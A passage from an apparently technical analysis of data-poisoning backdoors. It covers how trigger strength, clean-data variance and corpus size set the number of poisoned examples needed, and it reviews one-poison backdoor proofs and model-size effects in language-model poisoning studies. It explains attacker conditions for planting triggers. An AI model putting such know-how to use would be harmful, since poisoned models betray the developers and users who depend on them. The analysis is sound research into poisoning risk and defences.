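This makes a good case that feature learning helps backdoors, but it doesn't prove that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. A text trigger is usually a fixed string, which doesn't get stronger as the corpus grows. If α is fixed, keeping πα⁴ constant means keeping π constant, so the attacker would need 22 times as many poisoned examples in a corpus 22 times as large, with or without feature learning. To succeed with the same number of examples, the attacker would have to make the trigger 2.2 times as strong.

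The theory doesn't include a count of poisoned examples, because it assumes unlimited training data and describes the poison only as a fraction. It also fixes u in the best direction for detecting the trigger. When the researchers let gradient descent choose the direction, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. Their tests used fractions from 1% to 36%, but the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest corpus, about 6,000 times less than the smallest fraction tested.

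The result depends on a fraction because the clean points have some scatter in every direction, including the trigger's, so training on them works against any weight the model puts on the trigger. If s is the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction, the linear version requires a constant πα²/s², and the version with feature learning requires a constant πα⁴/s⁴. A trigger is therefore easier to install in a direction with less scatter. Seddik and Seddik's commentary claims the opposite, that directions of large variance are easier, but its own formulas contradict this.

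If a text feature appears in a small share f of clean documents, its variance is about f. With α fixed, the linear version of the theory then requires π to be proportional to f, so the number of poisoned examples must be proportional to the number of natural occurrences. As f approaches zero, the required fraction does too. This link between the theory and the toy model is rough, because the presence of a word doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution. But it suggests that the theory's fixed fraction applies when clean data vary in the trigger's direction, and the theorem's fixed count applies when they don't.

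Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, also find that triggers work best in the directions where clean data vary least. They prove this for a linear classifier trained with squared error, and they see the same pattern in tests on a small image network.

Their main question is what happens if the attacker exaggerates the trigger in training but can't do so later, as with a sticker on a road sign. Under fairly general conditions, the classifier's learned weight on the trigger is approximately

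Aα / (B + Cα²),

where α is now the strength in training only, and A and C are both proportional to the poisoned fraction when it is small. At first, a stronger training trigger leaves a larger imprint. But when the trigger is very strong, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, so the classifier learns less about it and the ordinary-strength trigger works less well.

The largest weight the attacker can achieve, using the best training strength, is A/(2√(BC)), which is proportional to the square root of the poisoned fraction. If the fraction is 22 times smaller, this weight is 4.7 times smaller. In this linear setting, an attacker whose trigger has a fixed strength in use can't fully make up for dilution by strengthening the trigger during training.

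### One poisoned example, made large enough

An attacker who can choose the size of an input may need only one poisoned example. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one example can install a backdoor even if the attacker doesn't know the individual clean examples. The proof covers linear classification and regression, and a 2026 revision extends it to a common type of neural network.

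For the linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example at a distance r from the origin. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example. Let τ be an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poison and any clean example, n the number of clean examples, R the largest distance of a clean example from the origin, and C the weight that training gives to errors. The attack works with high probability if

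r > ½ × [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)].

The n clean examples can counteract the poison by at most about nτR in total, so when n is large, the poisoned example needs a length of about nτR to outweigh them. With 50,000 clean examples, a τ of 0.1 and an R of 1, that is about 5,000 times the length of the longest clean example. Doubling the clean data doubles the required length, so the number of poisoned examples stays at one only because that example gets longer.

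The exception is a direction that clean data don't use. The cosine is then zero, and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, which doesn't depend on n. The backdoored classifier also gives exactly the same answers on clean data as an unpoisoned one. This is the same special case as in Manoj and Blum's theorem.

The attacker has to know the size of the training set, the training method and its settings, and limits on the size of the inputs and outputs. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to the input, and this multiple can be much larger than the input. The result for neural networks also requires very wide layers and weights that stay fairly close to their starting values, which limits how far the network can learn new features.

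In practice, smaller poisoned examples worked. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, and in the classification tasks one poisoned example produced the chosen answer on every triggered input. On three of the datasets, including a spam dataset and the CIFAR-10 images, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest clean one. For CIFAR-10, the change needed to trigger the backdoor was still about four times that size.

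The theorem doesn't imply that one document could poison a language model, because a document consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and its writer can't multiply their numerical representations by 5,000. Developers also commonly cap the size of each weight update, which limits the influence of an extreme example. But a document may still have more influence if it is longer, repeats the trigger, or appears in the corpus several times, so a count of poisoned examples means little unless the influence of each one is limited.

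### Do larger models simply learn faster?

Souly and colleagues suggest another reason for the near-constant count. Larger models may be more sample-efficient, meaning they learn as much from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution from their larger corpora.

Differences in sample efficiency between models of different sizes can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in the fine-tuning experiments, where model size didn't change. Sample efficiency couldn't have offset the extra clean data there, so the dilution must have had only a weak effect.

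Sample efficiency could still matter in the main pretraining series. The best evidence that model size helps comes from experiments that kept the clean data the same. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model showed the planted behaviour far more often than the smallest after the same dose, and in Lelle's adapter experiments, the larger of two models needed fewer poisoned examples. The toy model could represent this effect as a larger step for each poisoned example.

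If dilution is as weak as in the toy model, larger models would need to be only slightly more efficient at learning from poisoned examples to cancel it. The larger corpus would raise the number of examples needed by 29%. A model with 21.7 times as many parameters would offset that increase if the number it needed fell as N^(−0.08), where N is now the number of parameters. Lelle's results imply a much stronger effect, with exponents between −0.28 and −0.75. With those exponents, the 13-billion-parameter model should have needed only 13% to 55% as many documents as the 600-million-parameter one, even after allowing for dilution.

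The onset of gibberish doesn't show such a large drop. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly three-quarters as many of those documents as the smallest model. Either model size helps less with learning gibberish in pretraining than it did with learning labels in an adapter, or dilution is stronger in pretraining than the toy model suggests and the larger models' sample efficiency hides part of its effect.
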